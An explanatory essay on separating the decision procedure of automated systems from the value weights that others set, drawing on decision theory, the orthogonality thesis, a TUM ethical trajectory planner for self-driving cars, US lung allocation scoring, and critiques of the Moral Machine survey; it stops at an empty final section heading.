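# Separating decision procedures from value weights, and who should set the weights

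## What it means to separate a decision procedure from its values

Some automated systems choose between actions that put different people at risk. A driving computer may have to brake or swerve, and a matching program ranks patients for a donor lung. Engineers can build the decision procedure, a fixed part that predicts the results of each option and applies a rule to choose one, and leave a short list of numbers, the value weights, for someone else to set. Each weight determines how much one kind of harm, or harm to one party, counts relative to another. The weight supplier might be a regulator, a legislature, the owner of the machine, or the public through a survey.

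People who disagree about whether a cyclist's injury should count for more than a passenger's can still agree on how to estimate the chance of either injury. Separating the decision procedure from its values lets engineers make those estimates without settling the disagreement. If a society later changes its mind, it can change the weights without rebuilding the rest of the system.

### The weighted sum

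The fixed part has three components. The first predicts how likely each party is to come to harm under each option. The second is a harm scale, a measure that turns injuries, deaths and other losses into numbers, so that a broken leg and a death can enter the same calculation. The third is the choice rule, and the simplest choice rule is the weighted sum. For an option *a* and parties numbered 1 to *n*, it computes a total:

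T(a) = w₁·p₁(a)·h₁ + w₂·p₂(a)·h₂ + … + wₙ·pₙ(a)·hₙ

Here pᵢ(a) is the probability that party *i* suffers harm if the system takes option *a*, hᵢ is the size of that harm on the harm scale, and wᵢ is the value weight on harm to party *i*. The product pᵢ(a)·hᵢ is the party's expected harm. The rule picks the option with the lowest total weighted expected harm. The weight supplier controls the weights wᵢ, and the engineers control everything else.

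Suppose a car must choose between two manoeuvres, and the only possible harm is a serious injury, which has size 1 on the harm scale whether the passenger or the cyclist suffers it. The weight given to the passenger's injury stays at 1, while the weight given to the cyclist's varies.

| | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total, cyclist's weight 1 | Total, cyclist's weight 1.75 | Total, cyclist's weight 2 |
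|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre A | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.0135 | 0.014 |
| Manoeuvre B | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.0135 | 0.015 |

With equal weights, the car takes B. If the cyclist's weight, w, is 2, it takes A. The choice switches where 0.010 + 0.002w = 0.003 + 0.006w, or w = 0.007/0.004 = 1.75. At that weight, the extra risk that A places on the passenger (0.007) balances the extra risk that B places on the cyclist (0.004). Another pair of manoeuvres would have another switching point. A supplier who sets the weight at 2 has therefore chosen a policy for every future pair of risks, most of which nobody has listed.

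Only the ratio between weights affects the car's choices, so weights of 1 and 2 produce the same choices as 50 and 100. Each weight multiplies a score on the harm scale, so if engineers doubled the score for a cyclist's injury, the car's behaviour would change exactly as if they had doubled the weight applied to it. The supplier therefore needs to know which scale a weight of 2 multiplies to know what it means.

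The example uses probabilities because a self-driving car must act without knowing exactly what will happen. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, criticised discussing these cars through the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide whether to kill one person to save five. The bystander makes a single choice and knows its outcome, whereas a car makes a long sequence of choices from incomplete sensor data, each of which only changes how likely different outcomes are. Real vehicle planners also weigh comfort, speed and traffic law, in addition to injury.

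Lung transplantation in the United States works in roughly this way. In 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the allocation rules, introduced a composite score for lung candidates. The score adds up grounds for priority instead of harms, so the candidate with the highest total gets priority, but the arithmetic is the same. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), a candidate could originally earn up to 25 points for expected survival on the waiting list and 25 for expected survival after a transplant. Patient access, which favours children and people who once donated an organ, was worth up to another 25. Biological disadvantages such as a hard-to-match blood type were worth up to 15, and placement efficiency, which falls with the distance between the donor's and candidate's hospitals, up to 10. These maximum points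 are the weights, and they are set through a policy process rather than by a programmer.

### Where the idea comes from

Twentieth-century decision theory commonly separates what will happen from how much it matters. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey a few axioms can be modelled as attaching a number, called a utility, to each outcome and preferring the gamble with the highest average utility. They took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage combined their theory of utility with a theory of personal probability in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954). If a person's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, we can infer from those choices alone both a probability function, which represents what the person believes, and a separate utility function,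 which represents what the person wants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists three components of expected utility theory: the utilities, the probabilities, and an "aggregation norm" under which an act's value is its expected utility, Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ). The weighted sum is a special case, because if an outcome's utility is minus the weighted total of its harms, the option with the lowest T(a) has the highest expected utility. A builder who leaves the weights open lets an outsider set part of the utilities but keeps control of the probabilities and the aggregation norm.

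Expected utility theory supports this separation less than it seems to, though. Utility in this tradition summarises one agent's preferences, and the theorems don't specify how to weigh a cyclist's injury against a passenger's. Quiggin (2002) points out in *Expected utility* that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that their utility numbers had any normative significance. Savage warned readers not to confuse those numbers with the older notion of utility in situations without risk. Savage allowed that the "person" of the theory might be a family, a corporation or a nation, so a regulator could fill the role, but it would have to bring its own preferences about who gets hurt. Savage thought the probabilities were personal too. Two reasonable people with the same tastes and the same information might still act differently, because Savage believed there is "an element in decision apart from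 taste" that, like taste, cannot be settled by argument.

Decision analysis turned the theory into a working method in which someone outside the procedure supplies the values. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain how an analyst can break a hard choice into attributes, ask experts how each option performs on each attribute, and question the client about trade-offs until the answers fix the weights. They also point out that a weighted sum of the attributes represents the client's preferences only if those preferences meet certain independence conditions, which the analyst has to check.

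The sociologist Max Weber argued in the early twentieth century that people can use empirical science to learn which means will reach an end, and what they would sacrifice by using them, but not to decide which end to choose. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, made a similar point in a passage that Spender (2024) quotes as an epigraph in *Simon and Knight*: reasoning can begin only after someone has supplied "a set of should's" and a set of facts. In 1992, Hammond, Harvey and Hastie offered the division as practical advice for governments in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*. They argued that policymakers who handle scientific uncertainty without explicit methods end up mixing questions of truth with questions of justice, and so waste knowledge and quarrel needlessly.

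The best-known version in AI research is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues for it with a thought experiment. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" is a factual question, and a machine whose ultimate goal was to make paperclips could answer it just as well. The argument relies on David Hume's observation that statements about what is differ in kind from statements about what ought to be, or at least on the weaker point that people can settle matters of fact without first settling what is good.

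### Three claims that come apart

Arguments for leaving the weights open conflate three claims. The separability claim is that the weights can change without any change to the decision procedure. The neutrality claim is that the procedure itself favours no moral view. The responsibility claim is that whoever sets the weights, and not the builder, is responsible for the trade-offs the system makes. Neither the second nor the third claim follows from the one before it.

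In the example of the two manoeuvres, separability holds by construction, since only the cyclist's weight changed, from 1 to 2. It does not hold for every machine. The orthogonality thesis cannot establish it, because the thesis is only that some possible agent exists for a given goal. Arbital gives a counterexample to the stronger reading. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can pursue only goals defined over its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to refit with goals about the outside world. A more ordinary difficulty arises with systems that learn, such as the vehicles Roff describes, which learn how to act from rewards and penalties over many training episodes. If the weights entered through those rewards, they have shaped the whole learned policy, and changing them may mean training the system again.

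The lung score is a good test because its designers meant it to be separable. Valapour and colleagues call it "modular", meaning that the network can adjust each component's share to match the values of the transplant community. In November 2025 OPTN's board made such an adjustment, raising placement efficiency from 10 to 15 percent of the score and cutting the other components in proportion, so that each one worth 25 percent fell to 23.61. But the board also replaced the formulas that turn distance into points, and this affected distant candidates more than the new weight did. Under the old formulas, a candidate whose hospital lay 1,000 nautical miles from the donor's earned about 7.2 of the 10 points, 2.8 fewer than a candidate at the donor's own hospital. The new weight alone would have widened that gap to about 4.2 points, but with the new formula it is 11.25. The board could have left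 the formulas alone, so the case does not refute separability, but it does show that someone who reads only the published weights may learn little about the trade-off in force.

Even if a decision procedure can be fully separated from its weights, the choice of procedure is not morally neutral. The car could use the same predictions and harm scale, and still let someone else supply the cyclist's weight, but minimize the largest single weighted risk instead of the weighted sum. With the cyclist's weight at 1.7, the weighted sum is 0.0134 for A and 0.0132 for B, so the car takes B. Under the other rule, A scores 0.010, the passenger's risk, and B scores 0.0102, the cyclist's weighted risk, so the car takes A. Both procedures accept any weights the supplier chooses, yet with identical weights they expose different people to danger. The sum lets a gain to one party make up for a loss to another,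 while the other rule considers only whoever is worst placed. This moral difference comes from the part the engineers wrote, and some moral views do not fit any such setting of weights. Roff makes the more general point that engineers of systems with several objectives must devise some way to rank the objectives or trade them off, and in doing so may privilege kinds of mathematics that "in turn privilege particular kinds of behaviors".

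Policy analysts have the same dispute about cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses, usually in money. The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* introduces two opposing views. Brian Mannix regards the method as a largely objective way of finding out what the public values. Adam Finkel replies that it covertly relies on values of its own, and discusses 65 value-laden decisions that analysts have to make. Some of the 65 may be too small to change a result, but anyone who calls a procedure neutral merely because its weights came from elsewhere still has to defend that claim.

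Finally, even if neutrality also holds, and everyone accepts the weighted sum as fair to all moral views, the builder can still be responsible for the outcome. Suppose the regulator has asked for equal weights, but the car's prediction software, through an honest error, reports every cyclist's risk at half its true value. The software reports the cyclist's risk as 0.002 under A and 0.006 under B, which makes the totals 0.012 and 0.009, so the car takes B. The cyclist's true risks are 0.004 and 0.012, which make the true totals 0.014 and 0.015, so under the regulator's weights the car should have taken A. In effect, the cyclist counted for half as much as the passenger. The regulator never chose that trade-off. It came from a calibration error, not a moral view, so the fault lies with whoever built or tested the predictor.

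A builder could still be partly responsible for a harm even if its predictor were accurate. If an owner set the cyclist's weight at zero, for example, the manufacturer would have contributed to the result by selling a car that accepted a zero. Roff argues that engineers cannot "encode" ethics and then disclaim responsibility for it.

The dispute over the lung score divides along similar lines. In the public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the directors of the lung transplant program at Tampa General Hospital ask the board to restore the old weights. Their complaint is to those who set the weights. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, also wants the old weights back but sees a deeper problem in the structure of the score. Sinha argues that the score has no way to account for sicker patients gaining less from a transplant beyond some threshold, and that repeatedly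 changing the weights cannot fix this. If Sinha is right, part of the complaint should go to the people who designed the score.

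## How a vehicle planner can leave the harm weights open

The example of the two manoeuvres gave the options and their risks. A real vehicle has to generate its own options and estimate the risks of each. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) that does both but still leaves its main moral weights for others to set.

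### From possible paths to risks

At each time step, the planner samples many trajectories that the car could follow from its current position and speed, and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user. It sorts the trajectories into four validity levels and keeps only those in the best level that isn't empty. It then calculates a cost for each remaining trajectory, and the car follows the one with the lowest cost.

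Risk here means expected harm. A neural network predicts the future position of each of the other road users as a bell-shaped spread around the most likely path. The planner then estimates the probability of a collision from how much of that spread overlaps with the space the car would occupy. This estimate accounts for uncertainty about other people's movements, but not for errors in detecting them or in controlling the car.

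The harm scale runs from 0 to 1, and a road user's score on it depends mainly on Δv, the sudden change in velocity that the road user undergoes in a collision. For road user A in a collision with B:

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still, Δv is about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. A logistic curve then converts Δv into harm:

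H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The team fitted the constants to a US government database of crash reports, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is the estimated probability of a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The estimate leaves out age, gender and property damage. Geisslinger and colleagues decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but H in effect counts them alike because it measures only the chance of reaching level 3 or higher.

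A vehicle could collide with a road user at many moments along a trajectory. Because these possible collisions are not independent, the planner takes the highest value of p·H along the trajectory as that person's risk, R, instead of adding the values up.

### The limit on acceptable risk

The four validity levels, from worst to best, are trajectories that are physically impossible, trajectories that lead to a collision, trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid trajectories. Sorting by level is a priority rule, which means that one consideration always comes before another, no matter how much of each is at stake. A trajectory just over the risk limit ranks below any valid one, however much time it would save. In one of the team's illustrations, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind.

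For each valid trajectory, the planner adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and slow progress towards the destination. A faster journey can therefore outweigh some extra risk, as long as the risk stays under the limit. If no valid trajectory exists, the planner compares the remaining options on risk alone.

Whoever sets the risk limit decides how much danger a car may impose to reach its destination. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that authorities already do this implicitly when they set speed limits. The researchers suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication of where the risk limit might lie, but they expect the public to demand that machines be much safer.

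### What each weight does

The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- Overall risk, J_B, is the average of all *n* road users' risks: (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n.
- Equality, J_E, is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every pair.
- The worst-off term, J_M, is the largest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability, raised to a power: (max Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1.
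- Responsibility, J_R, is a discount for risk to people who helped create the danger: r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, where each rᵢ is at least 0 and less than 1.

Raising w_B shifts the planner's choice towards the trajectory with the lowest total risk, raising w_E towards an even spread of risk, and raising w_M towards avoiding the most severe possible injury. These aims can conflict. Suppose trajectory 1 passes close to a cyclist, while trajectory 2 gives the cyclist slightly more room but takes the car nearer to an empty parked lorry. Hitting the lorry is unlikely but would be very bad for the passenger.

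| | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Overall risk, J_B | Equality, J_E | Largest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Trajectory 2 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.8 |

If only overall risk counts, the car takes trajectory 1. If equality has the same weight as overall risk, the weighted total is 0.007 for trajectory 1 and 0.004 for trajectory 2, so the car takes trajectory 2. This raises the passenger's risk by 0.003 and lowers the cyclist's by 0.001. The car chooses trajectory 2 whenever w_E is above a quarter of w_B.

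If the worst-off term gets the same weight too, with γ at 1, the totals become 0.507 and 0.804, and the car goes back to trajectory 1. The worst-off term dominates because it leaves out probability, which makes its values a hundred times larger than the others. The team introduced the exponent γ to reduce these values, since raising a number below 1 to a higher power shrinks it. In this example, γ has to exceed about 26 before the choice switches again. Equal weights therefore don't give the principles equal influence, and a supplier who knows the weights but not γ can't tell which principle determines the choice.

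These weights also differ from the value weights in the earlier example because they apply to principles, not people. The first three terms treat passenger and cyclist identically, so no setting of w_B, w_E and w_M can make the car favour its passenger. Only the responsibility scores, rᵢ, distinguish between people. In the overall-risk term, a person with score r counts 1 − r times as much as a person with a score of zero. For a cyclist with a score of zero to count 1.75 times as much as the passenger, the passenger's score would have to be about 0.43.

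The planner assigns these scores on three grounds. The first is breaking traffic rules. For each road user, the planner calculates the area that person could reach both physically and legally, and if a possible collision lies outside it, the person bears some responsibility. The second is vehicle type. Drivers and passengers of motor vehicles get a small score whatever they do, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. The third is room to avoid the collision. A road user who had more of it, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash, gets a higher score. The team leaves how much each violation should count to later research.

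Geisslinger and colleagues want a score of 1 to cancel a person's contribution to overall risk exactly, and they keep scores below 1 so that nobody's risk drops out. However, their preprint divides J_B by the number of road users but not J_R. Taken literally, with four road users, a score of 0.3 would give that person's risk a negative weight in these two terms, so a trajectory would rate better on them the more it endangered that person. The missing division is presumably a slip in the printed formula. If the same error were in a car's software, inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal it.

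### What the simulations showed

The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others constructed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users follow fixed paths and don't react to the car, and gave the remaining principles equal weight. They compared the result with two other planners: a "selfish" one that minimised only the risk to its own car, and a "standard" one that took no account of risk.

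Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the team compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users to significantly less. These users still faced more risk than other groups because collisions injure them more severely.

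The harm from simulated crashes is less encouraging, because for vulnerable road users it was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes, and regard the crash results as essentially confirming the risk results. That seems too generous. The planner is built to minimise its own risk estimates, so a fall in those estimates mainly shows that the minimisation works. The crashes are the better test of whether pedestrians and cyclists are safer.

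The experiment also used only one set of weights, so it couldn't show how the car's behaviour would change if a supplier chose different ones. Wei and Wang (2023) give a hint in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*. They modified the planner by adding a cost for total risk and improving the prediction network, then ran the original and modified versions in 2,000 scenarios. The share of scenarios completed rose from 70.70 to 77.95 percent, and total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16. But harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45, and their share of all harm outside the car rose from 29 to 42 percent. Wei and Wang suspect that they gave the new term too much weight. Their results can't confirm this because they also changed the predictor, but the pattern is what one would expect from a rule based only on the total.

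The TUM planner supports the separability claim well. It recalculates every cost at every time step, so new weights would take effect immediately, and the neural network that predicts other people's movements wouldn't need retraining. However, Geisslinger and colleagues worry that pedestrians will step in front of automated cars once they know the cars will stop. If new weights made cars more cautious around pedestrians, people might well cross the road differently, and a network trained on their old behaviour would predict badly. This problem wouldn't appear in a simulation where nobody reacts to the car.

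Geisslinger and colleagues say that the weights and the risk limit should come from a social consensus among all road users, and they propose studies of what users prefer. They also call user choice an important requirement and suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different settings. These aims can conflict, because a cyclist would have a say in the consensus but not in a vehicle owner's private setting. TUM (2023) reported in February that the team had validated the software only in simulation and planned to test it on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

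### Dividing the work between society and manufacturers

Even if the weights should reflect a "social consensus", some person or institution has to write them down. In 2019, Aliman, Kester and colleagues proposed, in *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*, separating responsibility for a system's ability to solve problems from responsibility for its ethical ability. The ethical ability depends on values that people specify in an "ethical goal function", an explicit formula that ideally captures what people should want.

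In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) have the legislature pass laws that constrain the system's goals, and the organisation that operates the system write the goals within those laws. In their scheme, the manufacturer tests the system for safety and security, before deployment and throughout its life. The system also has to explain its choices by reporting what would have happened under other courses of action (counterfactuals), and courts and auditors can use these records later. Lawmakers and operators observe the results and revise the goals, in what Aliman and Kester call a socio-technological feedback loop. Their earlier paper, *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), compares these revisions to elections, which also take place at regular intervals.

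The scheme depends on separability. Aliman and Kester acknowledge in *Moral programming* that it needs a system design in which people can combine any goals with any level of problem-solving ability. They point out that one such design is enough, so they don't need the stronger reading of the orthogonality thesis. Their examples include deep-learning systems and planners that calculate the value of each action from its possible results, which would include the TUM planner.

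The second example is more doubtful, since changing the weights may mean retraining a system that learned from rewards. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that builders accept this because planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computing power, while a learned policy does most of the computation in advance. For a system with only one task, that is often a sensible tradeoff. Keeping the weights adjustable therefore takes more computing power, which gives a manufacturer that wants a cheaper or faster system a reason not to do it.

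Aliman and Kester (2019) also discuss what form the goals should take, in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*. They start from the familiar worry that a system told to make all people happy might take this literally and kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy. They think such failures arise partly because classical utilitarianism scores only the final state of the world, U(s′). Their alternative, augmented utilitarianism, scores the whole transition from a particular person *x*'s point of view, as Uₓ(s, a, s′), where s is the starting situation, a the action and s′ the result.

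Suppose two crashes leave a cyclist with the same broken leg. In one, the car brakes too late, and in the other, it swerves into the cyclist to protect its passenger. If s′ describes only the injuries, U(s′) gives both crashes the same score, but Uₓ(s, a, s′) can score the second as worse. The weighted sum described earlier can't make this distinction because it uses only the probability and size of each harm.

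The extra detail makes the supplier's job much harder. People would have to judge whole sequences of events, perhaps by experiencing them in virtual reality, and Aliman and Kester concede that nobody can do this for every possible scenario. Any real goal function will therefore be an approximation. Gros, Kester and colleagues have since developed a goal function for automated vehicles in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025).

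Augmented utilitarianism is not quite as neutral as Aliman and Kester suggest when they describe it as non-normative, an empty structure that society fills with its own values. In *Moral programming*, they rule out conventional utilitarian goal functions for large-scale public systems, citing theorems which show that no ranking of populations by size and welfare can satisfy a set of plausible ethical conditions. It is far from clear that these theorems are relevant to a car's choice between two lanes. Even so, a legislature that only wanted to minimise total harm would have to express that goal in some other form.

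### Changing the rule as well as the numbers

The TUM planner keeps its choice rule and lets outsiders adjust the numbers, while Ethical Valence Theory lets them choose the rule too. In the theory, presented in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020), every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more severe their injury would be. Each road user also has a "valence", a rank based on how acceptable the public would find it to protect them ahead of others. A "moral profile" then determines how the vehicle resolves conflicts between its passengers and everyone else. The claims come from estimates of harm, while people outside the vehicle choose the criteria for the ranks and the profile.

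The theory applies only in dilemmas, when every available action would endanger the passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. At other times, an ordinary planner drives the car. Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the highest-ranked road user unless the risk to the passengers is severe. "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless the risk to a higher-ranked road user is severe. A collision counts as severe when Δv exceeds 7.78 metres per second if it is frontal, or 6.94 metres per second if it is with a pedestrian.

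In one hypothetical street scenario, the car must hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest rank.

| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 metres per second | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the lower speed, neither the wall nor the pedestrian collision is severe, and the two profiles do what their names suggest. At the higher speed, every collision is severe, so each profile's exception applies. The altruistic car protects its passengers and runs over the pedestrian, while the egoistic car drives into the wall. A regulator that chose a profile by its name could, in the most dangerous cases, get the opposite of what it wanted.

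This approach differs from the TUM planner partly in its flexibility. Valences rank people but don't specify how much more one person's injury counts than another's. Below the severity threshold, the altruistic profile therefore accepts any increase in the passengers' risk for even a tiny reduction in the pedestrian's. A weighted sum would balance the two. However, a supplier who dislikes both profiles can ask for a third, whereas the TUM planner offers only new settings of the same formula. Evans and colleagues note that the third profile would need its own programming, so a change of moral view could mean changing the decision procedure itself.

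Flexible ranks also allow distinctions that some societies reject. The example ranking puts young pedestrians above old ones, following surveys of public preferences, but Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions based on age. The TUM planner does not take a person's age as an input. Evans and colleagues suggest that ranks based only on vulnerability, such as whether someone is on foot or in a car, might satisfy the German rule. They also warn that age can count twice, because older people are more likely to be seriously injured, which strengthens their claim, and may be given a different rank.

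Evans and colleagues discuss a further difficulty, using an example from the engineer Noah Goodall. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, it can reduce the expected injury by hitting the one wearing a helmet. But riders who learn of this policy have less reason to wear helmets, and more of them may be hurt in ordinary crashes. Evans and colleagues think it might be wise to leave helmets out of the calculation, even though helmets affect how badly a rider would be injured.

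## What the Moral Machine and later surveys measured

The designers of both planners want the public to supply some of the settings, but few people could tell a pollster what w_E should be. A choice experiment instead describes two outcomes and asks which is better. From many answers, researchers infer how much weight people give each feature of the outcomes. The largest choice experiment on self-driving cars is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) covers 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

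### The dilemmas and the effects

In every dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. The car will kill one group of up to five characters if it stays in its lane and another if it swerves. The user clicks on the outcome they think the car should choose. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a session test six traits, twice each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, younger against older, women against men, fit against large, and high social status against low. The other dilemma mixes characters at random. The dilemmas also vary in three other ways: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors allow about 26 million different dilemmas.

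The team summarised each factor with an average marginal component effect (AMCE). To get the effect of age, they took every group that appeared in an age dilemma, scored it 1 if the user spared it and 0 if not, and compared the averages:

AMCE(age) = P(spared | younger group) − P(spared | older group)

Both probabilities are averages over everything else that varied, such as the traffic signals and the lane. The website set these features at random, so the effect can't come from younger characters getting more green lights. Some combinations came up more often by design, and the team reweighted the answers to correct for that.

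The effect of age was 0.49. Because one of the two groups always survives, this means users spared the younger group in about 74.5% of age dilemmas and the older group in 25.5%. The other two strongest effects were the preferences for sparing humans over pets and more characters over fewer. The preference for people who crossed legally was moderate, while fitness, gender and being a pedestrian rather than a passenger had weak effects. The preference for staying in the lane was weaker still, at 0.06, or a split of 53 to 47.

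The team also computed the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and grouped countries with similar results into a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern cluster (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern cluster (Latin America, France and some places with French ties). The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern users also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and legal crossers over jaywalkers, to about the same degree.

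Moral Machine users in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. If regulators copied their own countries' answers, they would therefore give the rich the most extra protection in the most unequal countries.

### Why an effect is not a weight

A planner needs to know how much of one harm would balance another, and an AMCE doesn't contain that information. The age dilemmas put equal numbers of people on each side, and everyone in the losing group dies. If nothing else differed, a car that counted a young life 1.01 times as much as an old one would spare the younger group every time, and so would a car that counted it ten times as much. Telling these weights apart requires choices such as one child against two pensioners, which only the random dilemmas, one in each session, offer. Researchers could fit a model of such trade-offs to the public raw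 answers, but the published effects don't come from one.

An AMCE also combines the strength of users' preferences and the agreement between users in a single number. If three-quarters of users always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, the effect would be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if every user mildly favoured the young and let other features override this a quarter of the time. Users disagree much more in the first case, which matters a great deal when combining their answers into one policy.

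The mix of dilemmas also changes the result. In the website's age dilemmas, a younger group always faced an older one. If both groups had been the same age in half of these dilemmas, young and old alike would have been spared half the time in that half, because one group must die. The overall chance of being spared would then have fallen from 0.745 to about 0.62 for the young and risen from 0.255 to about 0.38 for the old. The effect, which is the difference between them, would have been 0.245 instead of 0.49, although nobody's morals had changed. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplementary material. They expect that adding such pairs would halve five of the nine effects, while those for staying in lane, sparing pedestrians and sparing legal crossers would grow.

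The size of a measured preference can change with the type of dilemma. The preference for humans over pets was among the strongest effects in the dilemmas designed to test it, but in the random dilemmas, replacing a lone adult with a cat lowered the chance of being spared by only 0.16.

### Objections and replies

About 70 percent of Moral Machine users were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues concede that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as the final word. They reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, and only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. Reweighting helps, but it assumes that a 60-year-old woman who plays the Moral Machine has the same views as one who would never visit the site. The team also argues that its sample resembles the people most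 likely to adopt driverless cars early. That is a weak defence of using the answers as harm weights, because these cars will also endanger many people who never buy one.

The form of the question is a bigger problem, because a user who thinks the car should ignore gender still has to choose whether it kills the men or the women. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one factor at a time, and offered about half of them a third option, treating both groups equally. On gender, 87.7 percent of those without the third option saved the women, while 97.9 percent of those with it chose equal treatment.

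These results can be reconciled, because someone who believes that gender shouldn't matter may still lean slightly one way when forced to break a tie, and a forced choice can't distinguish a slight leaning from a firm conviction. If 87.7 percent of people would save the women in a tie, the weight they give women could still be barely above 1. Bigman and Gray point out that a survey that made people choose between Black and white pedestrians might well uncover a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want to share the road with racist cars.

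Awad and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature* that the word "kill" appeared in Bigman and Gray's first two options but not in the third, and that equal treatment could just as well be described as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The wording did matter in Bigman and Gray's second study, of 843 Americans, which described the third option as deciding who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Support for that option dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7 percent wanted it to ignore status. On jaywalking, however, 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9 percent of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to one that also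 considered who they were.

The reply also drew on unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, users could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying versus swerving. Answers leaned clearly to one side for species, numbers, age and legal crossing. Status was the only factor for which the slider settings contradicted the choices in the dilemmas. Users had spared high-status characters more often, but the most common slider position was equal treatment.

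Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have kept the answers close to those choices. The disagreement about age therefore remains unresolved. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's first sample wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider answers favoured the young. On gender, fitness and status, however, results from both methods suggest that many people don't want a car to act on the preferences that their forced choices imply.

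Roff's objection to the trolley problem, that a real car must act without knowing the outcome, also applies to the Moral Machine. Krügel (2024) collects related criticisms in a doctoral dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Davnall argues that the best response to an unavoidable crash is always to brake hard. Himmelreich doubts that a car would often be unable to avoid a crash yet have enough control to choose its victim. Awad and colleagues admit that the certainty in their scenarios is unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. They also argue that society has to agree on rules for such dilemmas, however rare they are. That may be true, but a planner that compares small risks many times a minute needs weights for ordinary driving far more often than for such dilemmas.

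Some evidence suggests that uncertainty changes people's answers. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) summarises an experiment in which Meder and colleagues asked how likely a collision would have to be before a car should swerve. Most participants preferred the car to stay in its lane, and they were more likely to answer "never swerve" when the car drove itself. In the Moral Machine, where every outcome is certain, the preference for staying in lane is the weakest of the nine. The two studies differ in other ways, so uncertainty may not fully explain the difference.

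### Sharing out risk in ordinary traffic

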